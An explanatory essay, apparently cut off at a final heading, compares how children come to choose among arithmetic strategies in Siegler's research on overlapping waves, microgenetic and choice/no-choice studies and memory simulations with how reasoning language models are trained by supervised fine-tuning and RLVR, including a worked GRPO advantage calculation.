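# How strategy choice develops in children and what it suggests about reasoning-model training

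## Strategies, and how reasoning models are trained

In developmental psychology, strategy choice is how a learner who knows several ways to solve a problem comes to use one rather than another. Most research on it concerns children aged about four to ten who are learning arithmetic. A similar question now arises for language models. Developers train many of them to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Much of that training is practice, in which the model attempts a question many times, a program checks the answers, and the training makes the successful attempts more likely. Both children and models improve with practice, but their ways of solving problems may or may not change in similar patterns. Asking whether they do requires some vocabulary from each field.

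### Four ways to add 3 and 9

A six-year-old has several routes to the answer 12.

| Strategy | What the child does with 3 + 9 | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one | Counts out three, then nine more, up to 12 | 12 |
| Counting on from the larger number (the "min" strategy) | Starts at 9 and goes "10, 11, 12" | 3 |
| Decomposition | Turns the sum into 9 + 1 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12 | none |
| Recall | Remembers that 3 + 9 is 12 | none |

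The min strategy is named after the smaller, or minimum, number, which determines how many counts the child has to make. Decomposition depends on recall, since the child must already know the easier sums. The review *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities* gives the example of 8 + 6, which becomes 8 + 2 = 10 and then 10 + 4 = 14.

Psychologists define a strategy broadly, as a procedure or set of procedures for reaching a goal. Here, two strategies must differ in their steps, so a child who whispers the count and a child who says it aloud are using the same one. *Age-Related Differences of Individuals’ Arithmetic Strategy Utilization*, a study of arithmetic and anxiety about mathematics, describes a common framework that separates the strategies people have (the repertoire), how often they use each, which one they use on a given problem (selection), and how well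 they carry it out (execution). Selection in this sense need not be deliberate, since a child may start counting without deciding to.

Strategy selection and execution can fail independently. For example, a child might sensibly choose to count on from 9 to solve 3 + 9, but include the 9 itself in the count ("9, 10, 11") and answer 11. Researchers can estimate the two separately. *Uncovering Latent Cognitive, Metacognitive, and Neural Bases of Problem-Solving Deficits in Children* compared children who have dyscalculia, a lasting difficulty with arithmetic, with other children. Its statistical model estimated how likely it was that the child had counted, recalled or decomposed on each trial, with separate parameters for how efficiently children carried out a strategy and for switching between strategies. Recall accounted for 55.5% of trials with sums up to 10, but only 4.4% of trials with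 sums of 11 or 12, such as 3 + 9. Decomposition accounted for 12.6% of trials with these larger sums.

The min strategy, counting on from the larger number, is not always a child's best choice, even though it needs fewer counts (three instead of twelve on 3 + 9). Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, explained that each count is harder for a young child when counting on from an arbitrary number than when counting from one. On 9 + 1, the min strategy needs a tenth as many counts, which easily outweighs the added difficulty. On 5 + 5, it needs half as many, and counting from one still works better for some children. Adaptive choice therefore means using each strategy mostly on the problems where it works best for that learner. It also means knowing when memory is not good enough. A child who cannot confidently recall 3 + 9 does well to use a slower procedure such as counting,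 which psychologists call a backup strategy.

An older view of development left little room for such choices. Researchers influenced by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tended to describe children of a given age as having one way of thinking, which they later replaced with another. Siegler (2003), in *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*, recounts how this view applied to arithmetic. Children start school counting from one, switch during first grade to counting from the larger number, and recall the answers by third or fourth grade. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, quotes Siegler comparing this view of development to a staircase, with long periods of thinking in one way as the treads and sudden shifts as the risers.

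Siegler objected that one child, given the same sum on different occasions, will sometimes count from one, sometimes count on and sometimes recall the answer. In Siegler's overlapping waves account, the main change with experience is in how often the child uses each strategy.

### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers turn it into a reasoning model in three stages. The first is pretraining, which adjusts the weights to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has been exposed to many ways of doing arithmetic but has not been rewarded for using any of them. The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. The third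 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own solutions and an automatic check of the final answer determines the reward.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, call supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe. Real pipelines are more complicated. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first attempt called R1-Zero, which reasoned well but was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the developers started with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. They filtered the model's outputs to build material for another round of supervised fine-tuning, and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning aimed partly at helpfulness and harmlessness.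 *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, finds the same order of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the reports on Qwen3, another Chinese family of models, and notes that at the frontier the stages repeat. The recent open model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also follows this order, with reinforcement learning starting from versions that had already gone through thousands of steps of supervised fine-tuning.

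The loop matters for any claim about where a model's strategies come from. If a trained model solves equations in two ways, it may have learned both in pretraining, or copied one from the worked solutions. Reinforcement learning may then have changed only how often the model uses each. Researchers can't tell which of these happened by looking only at the finished model.

The text of reasoning that a model writes before its answer is its trace. For 3 + 9, a trace might run "9 plus 1 is 10, and 2 more makes 12", and a reader would put it down as decomposition. In the reward scheme that *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes for DeepSeek-R1, the checker gives one reward for a correct final answer and another for the required format, and it does not grade the trace at all. The model is free to reach 12 by any route. This is the feature of RLVR that makes the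 comparison with children interesting, since nobody tells the model which strategy to use. It is also a weakness, because a bad method that happens to give the right answer earns full reward. Traces need some care as evidence, too. Hu and colleagues list among the known failures of reasoning models cases where the written reasoning diverges from the computation inside the network. (A child's account of how she got an answer can be wrong as well.)

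### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for using rewards to update a model's weights. An earlier method, PPO, needed a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate.

Take one question and eight sampled answers, of which three are correct. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The advantage of answer *i*, meaning how much better it did than its group, is

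$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where *r* stands for the eight rewards and *std* for their standard deviation, a measure of spread. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation, in the version that He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, write out, is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. So:

- each of the three correct answers has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29;
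- each of the five wrong answers has an advantage of (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77.

The advantages sum to zero over the group. The update raises the probability of every token in the three correct traces and lowers the probability of every token in the five wrong ones. Every token in a trace has the same advantage, so if a correct trace contains a mistake that the model later corrected, the tokens in that mistake also get +1.29.

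Two mechanisms keep the weights from moving too far. The first tracks the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the model sampled the answer, and stops rewarding further movement once that ratio passes a set limit. The second penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. In the DeepSeekMath run, the weights changed only once after each round of sampling, so the ratio was still 1 when the update began and the first mechanism had little effect. The full objective also divides by the length of each answer, which can affect how long traces become.

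When all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a remedy, points out that this happens when questions are too easy or too hard, and also when the model's answers have become too similar. With one correct answer in eight, that answer's advantage is about +2.65, roughly twice what it was with three correct answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces this to the division by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the rewards are the same. A rare success on a hard question can therefore change the weights a good deal, reinforcing whatever strategy happened to produce it.

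DeepSeekMath scored answers with a learned reward model, whereas RLVR checks them directly. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. Both methods calculate the advantage the same way. DeepSeekMath's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose moderately, from 46.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 51.7% after reinforcement learning.

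Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show how many problems a model can solve only some of the time, though. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N sampled attempts. Suppose that on a four-question test, one model always solves the first two questions and never the others, so its Pass@1 and Pass@8 are both 50%. Another model solves each question on a quarter of its attempts. Its Pass@1 is only 25%, but the chance that it fails a question eight times in a row is 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10%, so its expected Pass@8 is about 90%. The second model is less reliable but can solve more of the questions. Hu and colleagues describe a dispute that depends on this difference. In some experiments, base models caught up with their RLVR-trained versions when N was large, while other researchers found that trained models produced solutions the base model lacked.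 Pass@N is still only an indirect measure of a model's repertoire of strategies, since a model could solve every question with one unreliable strategy.

### A child's practice and a model's training

Children in an experiment by Siegler and Eric Jenkins had far less practice than a reasoning model gets in training. The four- and five-year-olds worked on seven addition problems a day for about thirty sessions, some 210 problems in all. DeepSeekMath used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass through the set would take around 9.2 million attempts.

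Children and models also differ in what they retain between attempts. A child who worked out 3 + 9 yesterday may remember the answer today, provided she kept the problem in mind long enough to connect it with the result. Siegler gives limited working memory as one reason some children are slow to learn their sums. A model's 64 attempts at a question are separate samples from the same weights, so the thirteenth attempt has no access to the mistakes made in the twelfth. Only the change to the weights afterwards lasts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between fine-tuning, which alters the model's parameters, and learning from material in the prompt, which leaves them unchanged.

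Making twelve counts also takes a six-year-old time and patience, which gives the child a reason to look for a shorter method. A plain accuracy reward gives a model no such reason, because it is the same for a trace of fifty tokens as for one of five thousand. Adults also show children some methods and forbid others, though not always successfully. A teacher in one of Siegler's studies constantly told pupils not to count on their fingers, and teachers knew that children kept doing it in their laps or behind their backs. The closest thing to a lesson in a model's training is imitating worked solutions, and much of that happens before reinforcement learning starts.

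Feedback may be the deepest difference between how children learn and how reasoning models are trained, since GRPO has no training signal without a reward. Bower's *Learning in Waves* describes experiments by the psychologist Martha Alibali in which third and fourth graders worked through problems without hearing whether they had been right. Some of them still began to show a new approach in their gestures.

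Children and reasoning models differ greatly, but research on children is still a good source of hypotheses about models. It suggests checking whether a model uses several strategies even when its average results look like a single method, and whether a wrong answer came from the choice of strategy or from carrying it out. The research cannot show that children and models learn by the same mechanism. Almost any system that repeats what has worked will shift towards its more successful strategies, so similar learning curves are weak evidence of a shared cause. Better evidence comes from changing the supposed cause in a training run, such as the mix of practice problems, and seeing whether the model's choices change as predicted. Even if they do, the result would be evidence about models and would neither support nor weaken the theory of how children learn.

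### Names for what goes wrong

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping or begun to hurt. A model that has reached the answer 12 and then checks it four more times is overthinking, even if its strategy was good. Underthinking is stopping, or abandoning a promising line of reasoning, too early. He et al. describe both occurring in the same models, which reason too much on simple questions and persist too little on hard ones.

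A selection error is an error caused by using a strategy that does not fit the problem. For example, a child makes a selection error if she blurts out a half-remembered "11" for 3 + 9 when counting would have given her 12. A child who counts "9, 10, 11" gets the same wrong answer by counting incorrectly, so an observer cannot tell from the answer alone which error occurred.

Misgeneralization is extending what was learned in training to new cases where it is wrong, in a way that training did not rule out. Siegler gives several examples from school mathematics. Many children answer 1/2 + 1/3 with 2/5, adding the numerators and denominators separately as if they were whole numbers. Others judge 2.357 to be larger than 2.86 because it has more digits. That rule always works for whole numbers, so a child who has practised only on them has had no reason to doubt it.

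## Trial-by-trial studies and experiments with children

### Five strategies behind one average

By the late 1980s, researchers had accepted for about fifteen years that first and second graders add small numbers with the min strategy. Their evidence was that solution times rose linearly with the smaller number, which is the number of counts the strategy requires. This pattern held in Europe and North America, in ordinary and special education, and for individual children as well as groups.

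In a 1987 study, Siegler timed kindergarteners, first graders and second graders in the usual way but also asked them how they had solved the problems. Averaged over all trials, their times again rose with the smaller number. But the children described five strategies, and most children used at least three. Siegler wrote a year later that they had reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

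To check whether young children could accurately describe what they did, Siegler sorted the trials by the strategy the child reported. On trials where children said they had used the min strategy, the smaller number explained 86% of the variance in solution times, a better fit than earlier studies had found. On trials where they reported any other strategy, it never explained as much as 40%. If the reports had been unrelated to what the children did, the min model would have fit about equally well whichever strategy they reported.

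An invented example shows how an average could fit a strategy so well even though children used it on only about a third of trials. Suppose that recalling an answer takes 2 seconds, the min strategy takes 2 seconds plus 1 second for each count, and counting from one up to ten takes 10 seconds.

| Problem | Recall | Min | Counting from one | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 1 | 60% of trials, 2 s | 30%, 3 s | 10%, 10 s | 3.1 s |
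| 7 + 3 | 40%, 2 s | 30%, 5 s | 30%, 10 s | 5.3 s |
| 5 + 5 | 20%, 2 s | 30%, 7 s | 50%, 10 s | 7.5 s |

The averages rise in a perfectly straight line, by 1.1 seconds for each unit of the smaller number, as if every child had used the min strategy on every trial. Min counting accounts for only 0.3 of those 1.1 seconds. The rest arises because children recall less often and count from one more often as the smaller number grows. Real children's choices vary in a broadly similar way. Siegler found that they recall most often when both numbers are small and mainly count from one when both are large. The 1987 paper is titled *The perils of averaging data over strategies*.

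### Catching a discovery as it happens

Siegler's timing study showed that children use a mix of strategies, but it could not show how they start using a new one. Showing this requires a microgenetic study, which records behaviour trial by trial as the change happens. *The microgenetic method* (1991) lists three requirements: observing individual children throughout the period of change, observing them often relative to the speed of the change, and analysing each trial closely enough to infer what produced the change.

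Siegler and Jenkins studied four- and five-year-olds who had shown no sign in an initial test of knowing the min strategy, which is to count on from the larger number. Over about thirty sessions, they videotaped the children and asked after every problem how they had solved it, so they could find the exact trial on which a child first used the strategy. Siegler reported in 1988, while the study was still going on, that seven of the nine children had discovered it, some in the first five sessions and others only between the 25th and the 30th. Some knew they had found a new and quicker way to add, while others did not notice and even said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

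The biggest change came after the experimenters introduced sums such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23. The first of these takes 27 counts for a child who counts from one, but only three for a child who counts on from the larger number (the min strategy). Within two sessions, the min strategy's share of the trials that involved counting rose from 15% to 65%, and it stayed high when the experimenters went back to ordinary sums such as 7 + 4. Because this compares the same children before and after the new sums, ordinary practice may have contributed, but practice alone is unlikely to have produced so large a jump in two sessions. No one had taught the children the strategy, but the new sums gave them a reason to find it or, if they already had it, to use it.

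Bower reports that Siegler concluded from about fifty microgenetic studies that children find new strategies while they are succeeding at a task as well as while they are failing. The preschoolers in the Siegler and Jenkins study came up with various legitimate ways of adding but no illegitimate ones, such as counting the first number twice.

Children can also start using a strategy before they can report it. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes an experiment, published in 1998, in which Siegler and Stern gave German second graders problems of the form A + B − B, such as 18 + 7 − 7, once a week for eight weeks. A child can add and then subtract, or see that the sevens cancel and just say "18". Siegler and Stern counted a trial as a use of the shortcut if the child answered within four seconds and showed no sign of calculating. They classed the use as open if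 the child said she had not calculated, and as unconscious if she said she had added and subtracted.

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut without reporting it before they used it openly. Children who had practised mostly on problems of this kind used the unreported shortcut on 80% of the three trials just before their first open use, compared with 9% of trials in the experiment as a whole. The change in behaviour was abrupt. Children took an average of 12 seconds on the three trials before their first unreported shortcut and less than 3 seconds when they used it.

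Calling the children's early use of the shortcut "unconscious" is still an inference. A child might suspect that skipping the arithmetic is cheating, hide the shortcut for a few trials and then admit to it, which would produce the same sequence. In either case, the children's behaviour changed before their reports did.

Once children had used the shortcut openly, they kept using it for the rest of the session, but a week later fewer than 35% used it on each of the first four problems. By the end of that later session, more than 90% were using it again.

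Siegler and Stern also randomly varied which problems the children practiced. In four of the sessions, one group saw only problems where the shortcut works, while the other saw an equal mixture of these and ordinary problems such as 18 + 7 − 5. The children who saw only shortcut problems found the shortcut sooner and used it more. They also used it on more of the new problems at the end, including problems of the form A + B + B, where it gives the wrong answer.

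Siegler and Stern originally counted five strategies in this experiment. While building a computer simulation of it, Siegler came to think that there were only two, calculation and the shortcut, and that the other patterns appeared when the shortcut interrupted a calculation at different points. The number of strategies researchers count can therefore depend on whether they classify behaviour or the mechanism behind it.

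### Overlapping waves

Siegler generalized from findings like these in the overlapping waves account, which de Bordes, Boom and colleagues (2019) summarize in *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model*. According to this account, children shift among the strategies they already know, give up some old ones and discover new ones. On a graph of share of use against experience, each strategy forms a wave that rises and may later fall, and at most points several waves are well above zero. On the staircase view of development, one strategy should be close to 100% nearly all the time.

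The pattern appears well before children start school. Siegler and Zhe Chen had toddlers aged one and a half and two and a half try to get a toy from the middle of a table. The toddlers could choose from six tools, only one of which was suitable. According to Bower, nearly all of them used three or four strategies, including reaching, hitting at the toy with the wrong tool and asking their mothers. After an experimenter showed them the right tool, the younger ones did better but still often pleaded for help.

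The account fits a great deal of evidence, partly because it is loose. Almost any set of curves that cross would count as overlapping waves, and the account does not explain why children come to use one strategy more and another less. Boom and colleagues made it more precise with a statistical model that uses each child's position on a single scale of development to give the probability that the child will use each strategy. De Bordes and colleagues applied the model to 66 Dutch children, aged about eleven, who had to predict which way the last gear in a chain would turn. Some traced the push from gear to gear with a finger or their eyes, some labelled the gears left, right, left, right, and a few used the rule that the first and last gears turn the same way only if the number of gears is odd. The strategies could be ordered from tracing to the more abstract ones, which were faster and more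 accurate. Children also moved backwards along this order and sometimes skipped a step. However, the model works only where strategies can be ordered in this way.

Children sometimes change strategies less haltingly. In *What leads children to adopt new strategies?* (2006), five-year-olds learned class inclusion, the understanding that a bunch of five roses and three tulips contains more flowers than roses. Once they had discovered how to solve the problems, they seldom went back to their old way of answering. This may be partly because the old way was wrong, whereas a child who goes back to counting from one still gets the right sum. But that can't fully explain the difference, because in Alibali's experiments on equations such as 3 + 5 + 4 = __ + 4, the children's old methods were also wrong, and most of the children still changed gradually.

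Comparisons of age groups are weaker evidence for the overlapping-waves account than they seem. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018) report two experiments, each with about 160 Italian third and fifth graders. The younger children more often counted or used the right-to-left method they had learned for written sums, while the older ones more often recalled answers or broke the numbers up. Both age groups used every strategy, which Caviola and colleagues take as support for overlapping waves. But a group can show several strategies even if each child sticks to one. Siegler ruled this out for simple addition by finding that most individual children used three or more strategies.

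Microgenetic studies have a different weakness. They pack months of experience into a few weeks, so the changes they record may not be like those that happen more slowly in ordinary life. Lancaster University's *Microgenetic method* says the two seem to be alike apart from their speed. The class inclusion study partly supports this, since many of its children followed the path that earlier comparisons of age groups had predicted.

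### Separating a strategy from the choice to use it

Showing that children choose strategies well is harder than showing that they choose at all. Macmillan's *Young children's strategy choices*, a textbook figure based on Siegler's data, shows that four- and five-year-olds usually recall the answer to an easy sum such as 2 + 2 and usually count on a hard one such as 4 + 3. Children use visible strategies such as counting more often on problems that produce more errors. This pattern looks sensible, but it makes the accuracy of the two strategies hard to compare. Because children use recall mostly on easy problems and counting mostly on hard ones, recall looks more accurate than it would be if they used it on every problem.

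*Solving Math Problems Approximately* (Ganor-Stern, 2016) provides a real example of this bias. Israeli fourth graders, sixth graders and college students judged whether the answer to a multiplication such as 54 × 36 was larger or smaller than a given number. They either rounded and multiplied or relied on a rough sense of size. Nineteen of the children used only one strategy throughout. When the given number was fairly close to the answer, those who calculated made errors on 15% of trials, and those who relied on their sense of size made errors on 30%. Among participants who used both strategies, Ganor-Stern found no difference in errors between the two. This is probably because they calculated more often when the number was close and relied on their sense of size more often when it was far off, which hid the weakness of the rougher strategy.

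Comparing children who use only one strategy isn't a full solution, since those who calculate may already be better at arithmetic. Siegler and Lemaire introduced the choice/no-choice method in 1997 to deal with this. Each child first solves a set of problems using whichever of two or three strategies she likes. She then solves a similar set with each strategy, as the experimenter prescribes. The prescribed sets show how fast and accurate each strategy is for her on easy and hard problems, and the researcher can check her free choices against those results. Suppose a child gets 95% of hard sums right when she has to count and 60% when she has to recall. If she mostly recalls them when free to choose, her problem is how she chooses strategies. Caviola and colleagues point out that limiting children to a few strategies may exclude the best one.

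Children can improve on a test for reasons other than choosing strategies better. In a 1995 study of children learning multiplication, Lemaire and Siegler separated changes in how children choose strategies from changes in which strategies they use, how often they use each one, and how well they carry it out. These aspects affect one another. The usual backup strategy in multiplication is repeated addition, and Siegler notes that children often add the number one time too many or too few. On 8 × 4, they might add seven or nine fours and get 28 or 36. They make the same kinds of error when they recall answers from memory, and accurate repeated addition goes with accurate recall. This fits the idea that children remember the answers they have calculated, including the wrong ones.

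Most studies treat a choice as final once the child has started. Ardiale and Lemaire (2013), in *Within-item strategy switching in arithmetic*, tested whether children can change their minds partway through a problem. They asked 122 French third, fifth and seventh graders to estimate sums by rounding both numbers down or both up. For 23 + 49, which is 72, rounding down gives 60 and rounding up gives 80, so rounding up gives the closer estimate. A letter on the screen showed the child which strategy to begin with. After one second the problem changed colour, and the child could carry on or switch.

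The better strategy was obvious when both numbers were just above or just below a multiple of ten. On these problems, children switched strategies on 76.6% of trials that started them on the worse strategy and 15.7% of trials that started them on the better one. The gap between these rates grew from 33 percentage points in third grade to 57 in fifth and 91 in seventh. When the better strategy was less obvious, as with 32 + 56, the gap grew from 9 points to 26 and then 54.

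Older children switched more when it helped and less when it didn't, but they did not switch more often overall, so a raw count of switches would have missed the improvement. On the harder cases, third graders seemed to respond partly to effort. They switched away from rounding up, the more difficult strategy, on 49.7% of trials and away from rounding down on 35.4%. The experimenters picked the starting strategy and told the children they could change it, so the results show that children can revise a choice, but they don't show how often children do so without being told they can.

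Choosing a strategy also seems to use working memory. Ai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Central Executive Load*, used the choice/no-choice method with 233 Chinese fourth and sixth graders, who again estimated sums by rounding both numbers up or both down. Some children did only this, while others also had to remember a string of digits or letters, put three letters in alphabetical order, or keep adding 3 to a number in their heads. When the experimenters prescribed the strategy, every added task made the children less accurate, and the more demanding ones slowed them most. When the children could choose, every added task except the least demanding, remembering three letters, reduced the share of correct estimates.

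Ai and colleagues treat that share as a measure of how well the children's choices fit the problems. But a child who rightly decides to round up can still give an incorrect estimate by adding wrongly, and the second tasks did cause execution errors in the prescribed sets. Such errors probably account for some of the apparent harm to selection. Ai and colleagues also note that Imbo and Vandierendonck had found no effect of load on how accurately children carried out their strategies. That experiment used single-digit sums and a musical pitch-judgment task, which may not have been demanding enough to interfere.

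### Choices that suit the problem and choices that suit the learner

In both rounding experiments, the better strategy for a problem was whichever gave the closer estimate, regardless of the child. Fagginger Auer, Hickendorff and van Putten (2018) distinguish this definition of a good choice from two broader ones in *Training Can Increase Students’ Choices for Written Solution Strategies and Performance*. If only the problem matters, the best way to work out 1089 ÷ 11 is to notice that 1100 ÷ 11 is 100 and subtract one. If the definition also takes the child into account, long division is better for one who gets confused by the adjustment. The broadest definition adds the situation, such as a time limit or what the child thinks her class values. A pupil who believes that quick answers impress people may accept some extra mistakes.

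Between the national assessments of 1997 and 2004, Dutch sixth graders used the traditional written method for division less, but they did not take up the newer written method to the same extent. More of them wrote nothing down, and mental answers were much less accurate than written ones, which partly explains a large fall in performance. This comparison alone has the bias that the choice/no-choice method removes, since weaker pupils may be the ones who write less. In follow-up studies, however, researchers required lower-achieving pupils who had been dividing in their heads to write out their work, and the pupils' results improved. These pupils had been able to use a strategy that worked better for them but had not chosen it.

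Fagginger Auer and colleagues then tried to change which strategies such pupils chose on their own. They gave 147 below-average sixth graders three 15-minute training sessions. Half of the pupils had to write down their calculations and, after a wrong answer, received a step-by-step plan for doing so. The other half could work however they liked and were told only whether their answers were right. Afterwards, both groups wrote down more of their work and solved more problems. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much of this came from the training rather than from ordinary lessons or taking the same test twice. Still, the step-by-step plan had no detectable advantage on either measure over feedback on the answers alone, which is close to what a reasoning model gets from RLVR.

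### How far to trust the reports

Much of this evidence comes from asking children what they did, and their reports can be inaccurate. Caviola and colleagues note that children may over-report strategies that are easy to notice and under-report fast ones, and that younger children may lack the words to describe their strategies. Some preschoolers, for example, said they had counted from one after starting aloud from the larger number. Siegler and Jenkins could correct these reports because they had the videotapes.

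The best support for verbal reports comes from measures that do not depend on what the child says. In the 1987 study, children's reports predicted the pattern of their solution times. Ganor-Stern cites an eye-tracking study of the multiplication task in which people who said they had calculated looked longer at the numbers to be multiplied, while those who said they had gone by feel looked equally at these and the given number. Caviola and colleagues found similar differences between grades whether children described their strategies freely or picked from a list, but this is weaker support because both methods rely on self-report.

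Asking children how they got their answers might also change what they do. Citing the work with Jenkins, Siegler holds that from about the age of five, children's reports are valid and asking for them does not affect what children do. There is some reason to doubt the second claim in a long study. According to Bower, Siegler has also found that children learn much more when an experimenter asks them to explain why right answers are right and wrong ones are wrong. Saying how they got an answer demands less of children than explaining why it is correct, but a child who is asked after each of 210 problems may start to think about her methods more than she otherwise would.

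### Children who stick to one method

Some studies find much less variety in strategy use than Siegler did. Children varied less than adults in Ganor-Stern's task, where 75% of the children in each grade used a single strategy on at least 80% of trials, compared with 57% of the adults.

The largest set of classroom data shows the same pattern. *Children's Arithmetic Strategy Use and Strategy Change* (Sievert, Hickendorff and colleagues, 2025) analysed the written work of 1,947 German pupils on five problems at the end of third grade and the same five a year later. The problems included 702 − 698, which a child can solve by counting up from 698. Even so, 47.6% of third graders used the standard column method on nearly every problem, and another 25.0% nearly always wrote down only an answer. Only 5.7% used a broad mixture of strategies, and this fell to 1.7% by the end of fourth grade.

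But more than half of the pupils changed their pattern of strategy use during the year. The overall figures barely reflected this, since the column method accounted for 55.7% of solutions in third grade and 55.0% in fourth. Over the same period, the share of pupils who used it for nearly everything fell to 38.7%, while the share who combined it with mental calculation, depending on the problem, rose from 17.1% to 29.3%. Pupils who already knew more arithmetic were more likely to move to this combination.

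Sievert and colleagues probably underestimate the variety. They had to put every answer without written working into one category, which could include guesses and several different mental methods. With only five problems a year, they also could not tell whether a child would solve the same problem differently from one day to the next. But the difference from Siegler's results is too large for measurement alone to explain. The pupils in Sievert's study had learned a column method that works on every addition and subtraction problem, whereas the preschoolers who discovered the min strategy had not learned such a method at school. Children who have a reliable general method may have little reason to keep using others.

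### Whether variety causes learning

If having several strategies helps children learn, that would matter for teaching and perhaps for training models. The best-known evidence comes from Alibali's work on equations, which Bower describes. Children who used three or more spoken strategies at the start did better after instruction than those who used one or two, and were more willing to give up their earlier methods. Children whose gestures briefly expressed a different strategy from their words also gained more. On new problems with multiplication, children who had started with several strategies and changed gradually were the most accurate, while those who had switched abruptly scored much lower.

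The experimenters randomly assigned the type of instruction but not the number of strategies a child started with, so having more strategies may not have caused the learning. A child with three strategies for an equation may know more about equations or be more willing to experiment. She may also already be changing her mind, in which case the variety is a sign of learning rather than a cause. Alibali and colleagues saw the pattern in children with a wide range of intelligence test scores, which makes it less likely that brighter children simply have more strategies and also learn faster, but does not address the other explanations.

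Most experiments that do intervene have changed something else along with variety. Siegler argues that children who explain both right and wrong answers produce more strategies and can then pick the ones that apply most broadly. But explaining an answer could equally help them directly, by making them think about why a method works. In Siegler and Stern's experiment, children who practised on less varied problems discovered the shortcut sooner but also misapplied it more. This is evidence about variety in problems, which may not have the same effect as variety in strategies.

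Sievert and colleagues' results also count against the simple claim that using more strategies is better. Third graders who used a broad mixture of strategies got 44% of the problems right, compared with 71% for those who used the column method almost exclusively. The mixed group may have been weaker to begin with, so this does not show that variety hurt them. Learners need more than one strategy to shift to a better one, but extra strategies help little if they are unreliable or if the learner can't tell when to use them.

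In a direct test, researchers would teach an additional strategy to a random half of the children, keep practice otherwise the same, and compare how much the two groups later learned from new problems. This is hard to arrange because children arrive with their own strategies and invent others during the experiment. Researchers who train a language model have more control because they can choose which worked solutions it learns from.

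## Computer simulations of how children learn to choose

In 1984, Siegler and Jeff Shrager described a computer simulation that chooses between recalling and counting, much as a child does when she recalls 2 + 2 but counts to work out 4 + 3. The child seems to be judging which sums she knows, but the simulation makes similar choices without that judgement. This simulation and its successors describe strategy choice unusually precisely, because a program will not run until every step has been specified. They can show that a mechanism is enough to produce what children do, although a different mechanism might produce the same behaviour.

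### Answers competing in memory

The simulation links each problem to several possible answers, some of them wrong, and each link has a strength. In Siegler's example, 5 + 3 is linked to 6, 7 and 9 as well as to 8. This set of links is the problem's distribution of associations. A distribution is peaked if one answer has most of the strength and flat if several answers share it.

To recall an answer, the simulation draws one at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total strength. In Siegler's example for 2 + 1, the correct answer has a strength of 0.80 out of a total of 1.00, so the simulation draws 3 on 80% of attempts. It gives the answer it has drawn only if that answer's strength is above a threshold, called the confidence criterion. With a criterion of 0.5, it would give the answer 3 but reject a 4 with a strength of 0.1. On 3 + 5, which has a flat distribution, the strongest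 answer might have a strength of only 0.3, so the simulation would reject any answer it drew and fall back on counting. It therefore recalls the answers to easy sums and uses counting for hard ones, without measuring how hard a sum is.

The level of the criterion also affects whether the simulation counts or answers from memory. At 0.2, it would often answer 3 + 5 from memory and get it wrong, while at 0.9 it would count even on 2 + 1.

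Each time the simulation answers a problem, whether by counting or from memory, the link between the problem and that answer grows stronger. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, reuse the settings of the later simulations in this series, in which a right answer adds 0.06 to the strength and a wrong one adds 0.03. Counting mistakes are therefore stored in memory too, but the correct answer can still overtake them. In Siegler's simulation of multiplication learning, eight of the first ten answers to 8 × 9 were wrong, but by the end of learning the simulation answered 72 on 99% of trials. Repeated addition had produced 72 more often than any other single answer, so the link to 72 eventually became the strongest.

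### Why accurate counting brings counting to an end

Recall is the fastest strategy, and accurate counting makes it reliable. Siegler calls it somewhat ironic that the better a simulated child carries out a backup strategy such as counting, the sooner she stops using it.

Suppose two children each count out 5 + 3 ten times. Ignoring the small strengths that the links start with, the first child is right every time, so her link to 8 reaches a strength of 0.60. The second is right six times, says 7 twice and says 9 twice, so his link to 8 reaches 0.36 and his links to 7 and 9 reach 0.06 each. In the settings that Lieder and Griffiths describe, the confidence criterion is a random number between 0 and 1 each time a child tries to recall an answer, and the child can draw up to ten answers before giving up. The first child will therefore recall an answer about 60% of the time and the second only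 about 36%. She then gets extra practice at recalling 8, while he mostly keeps counting and making mistakes.

Siegler found that children's accuracy with backup strategies correlates strongly with how often they recall answers correctly. This holds for addition, subtraction and word identification. The simulation predicts this correlation, but it could also arise because children who are careful or have good memories do better at both.

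### Choosing in proportion to strength

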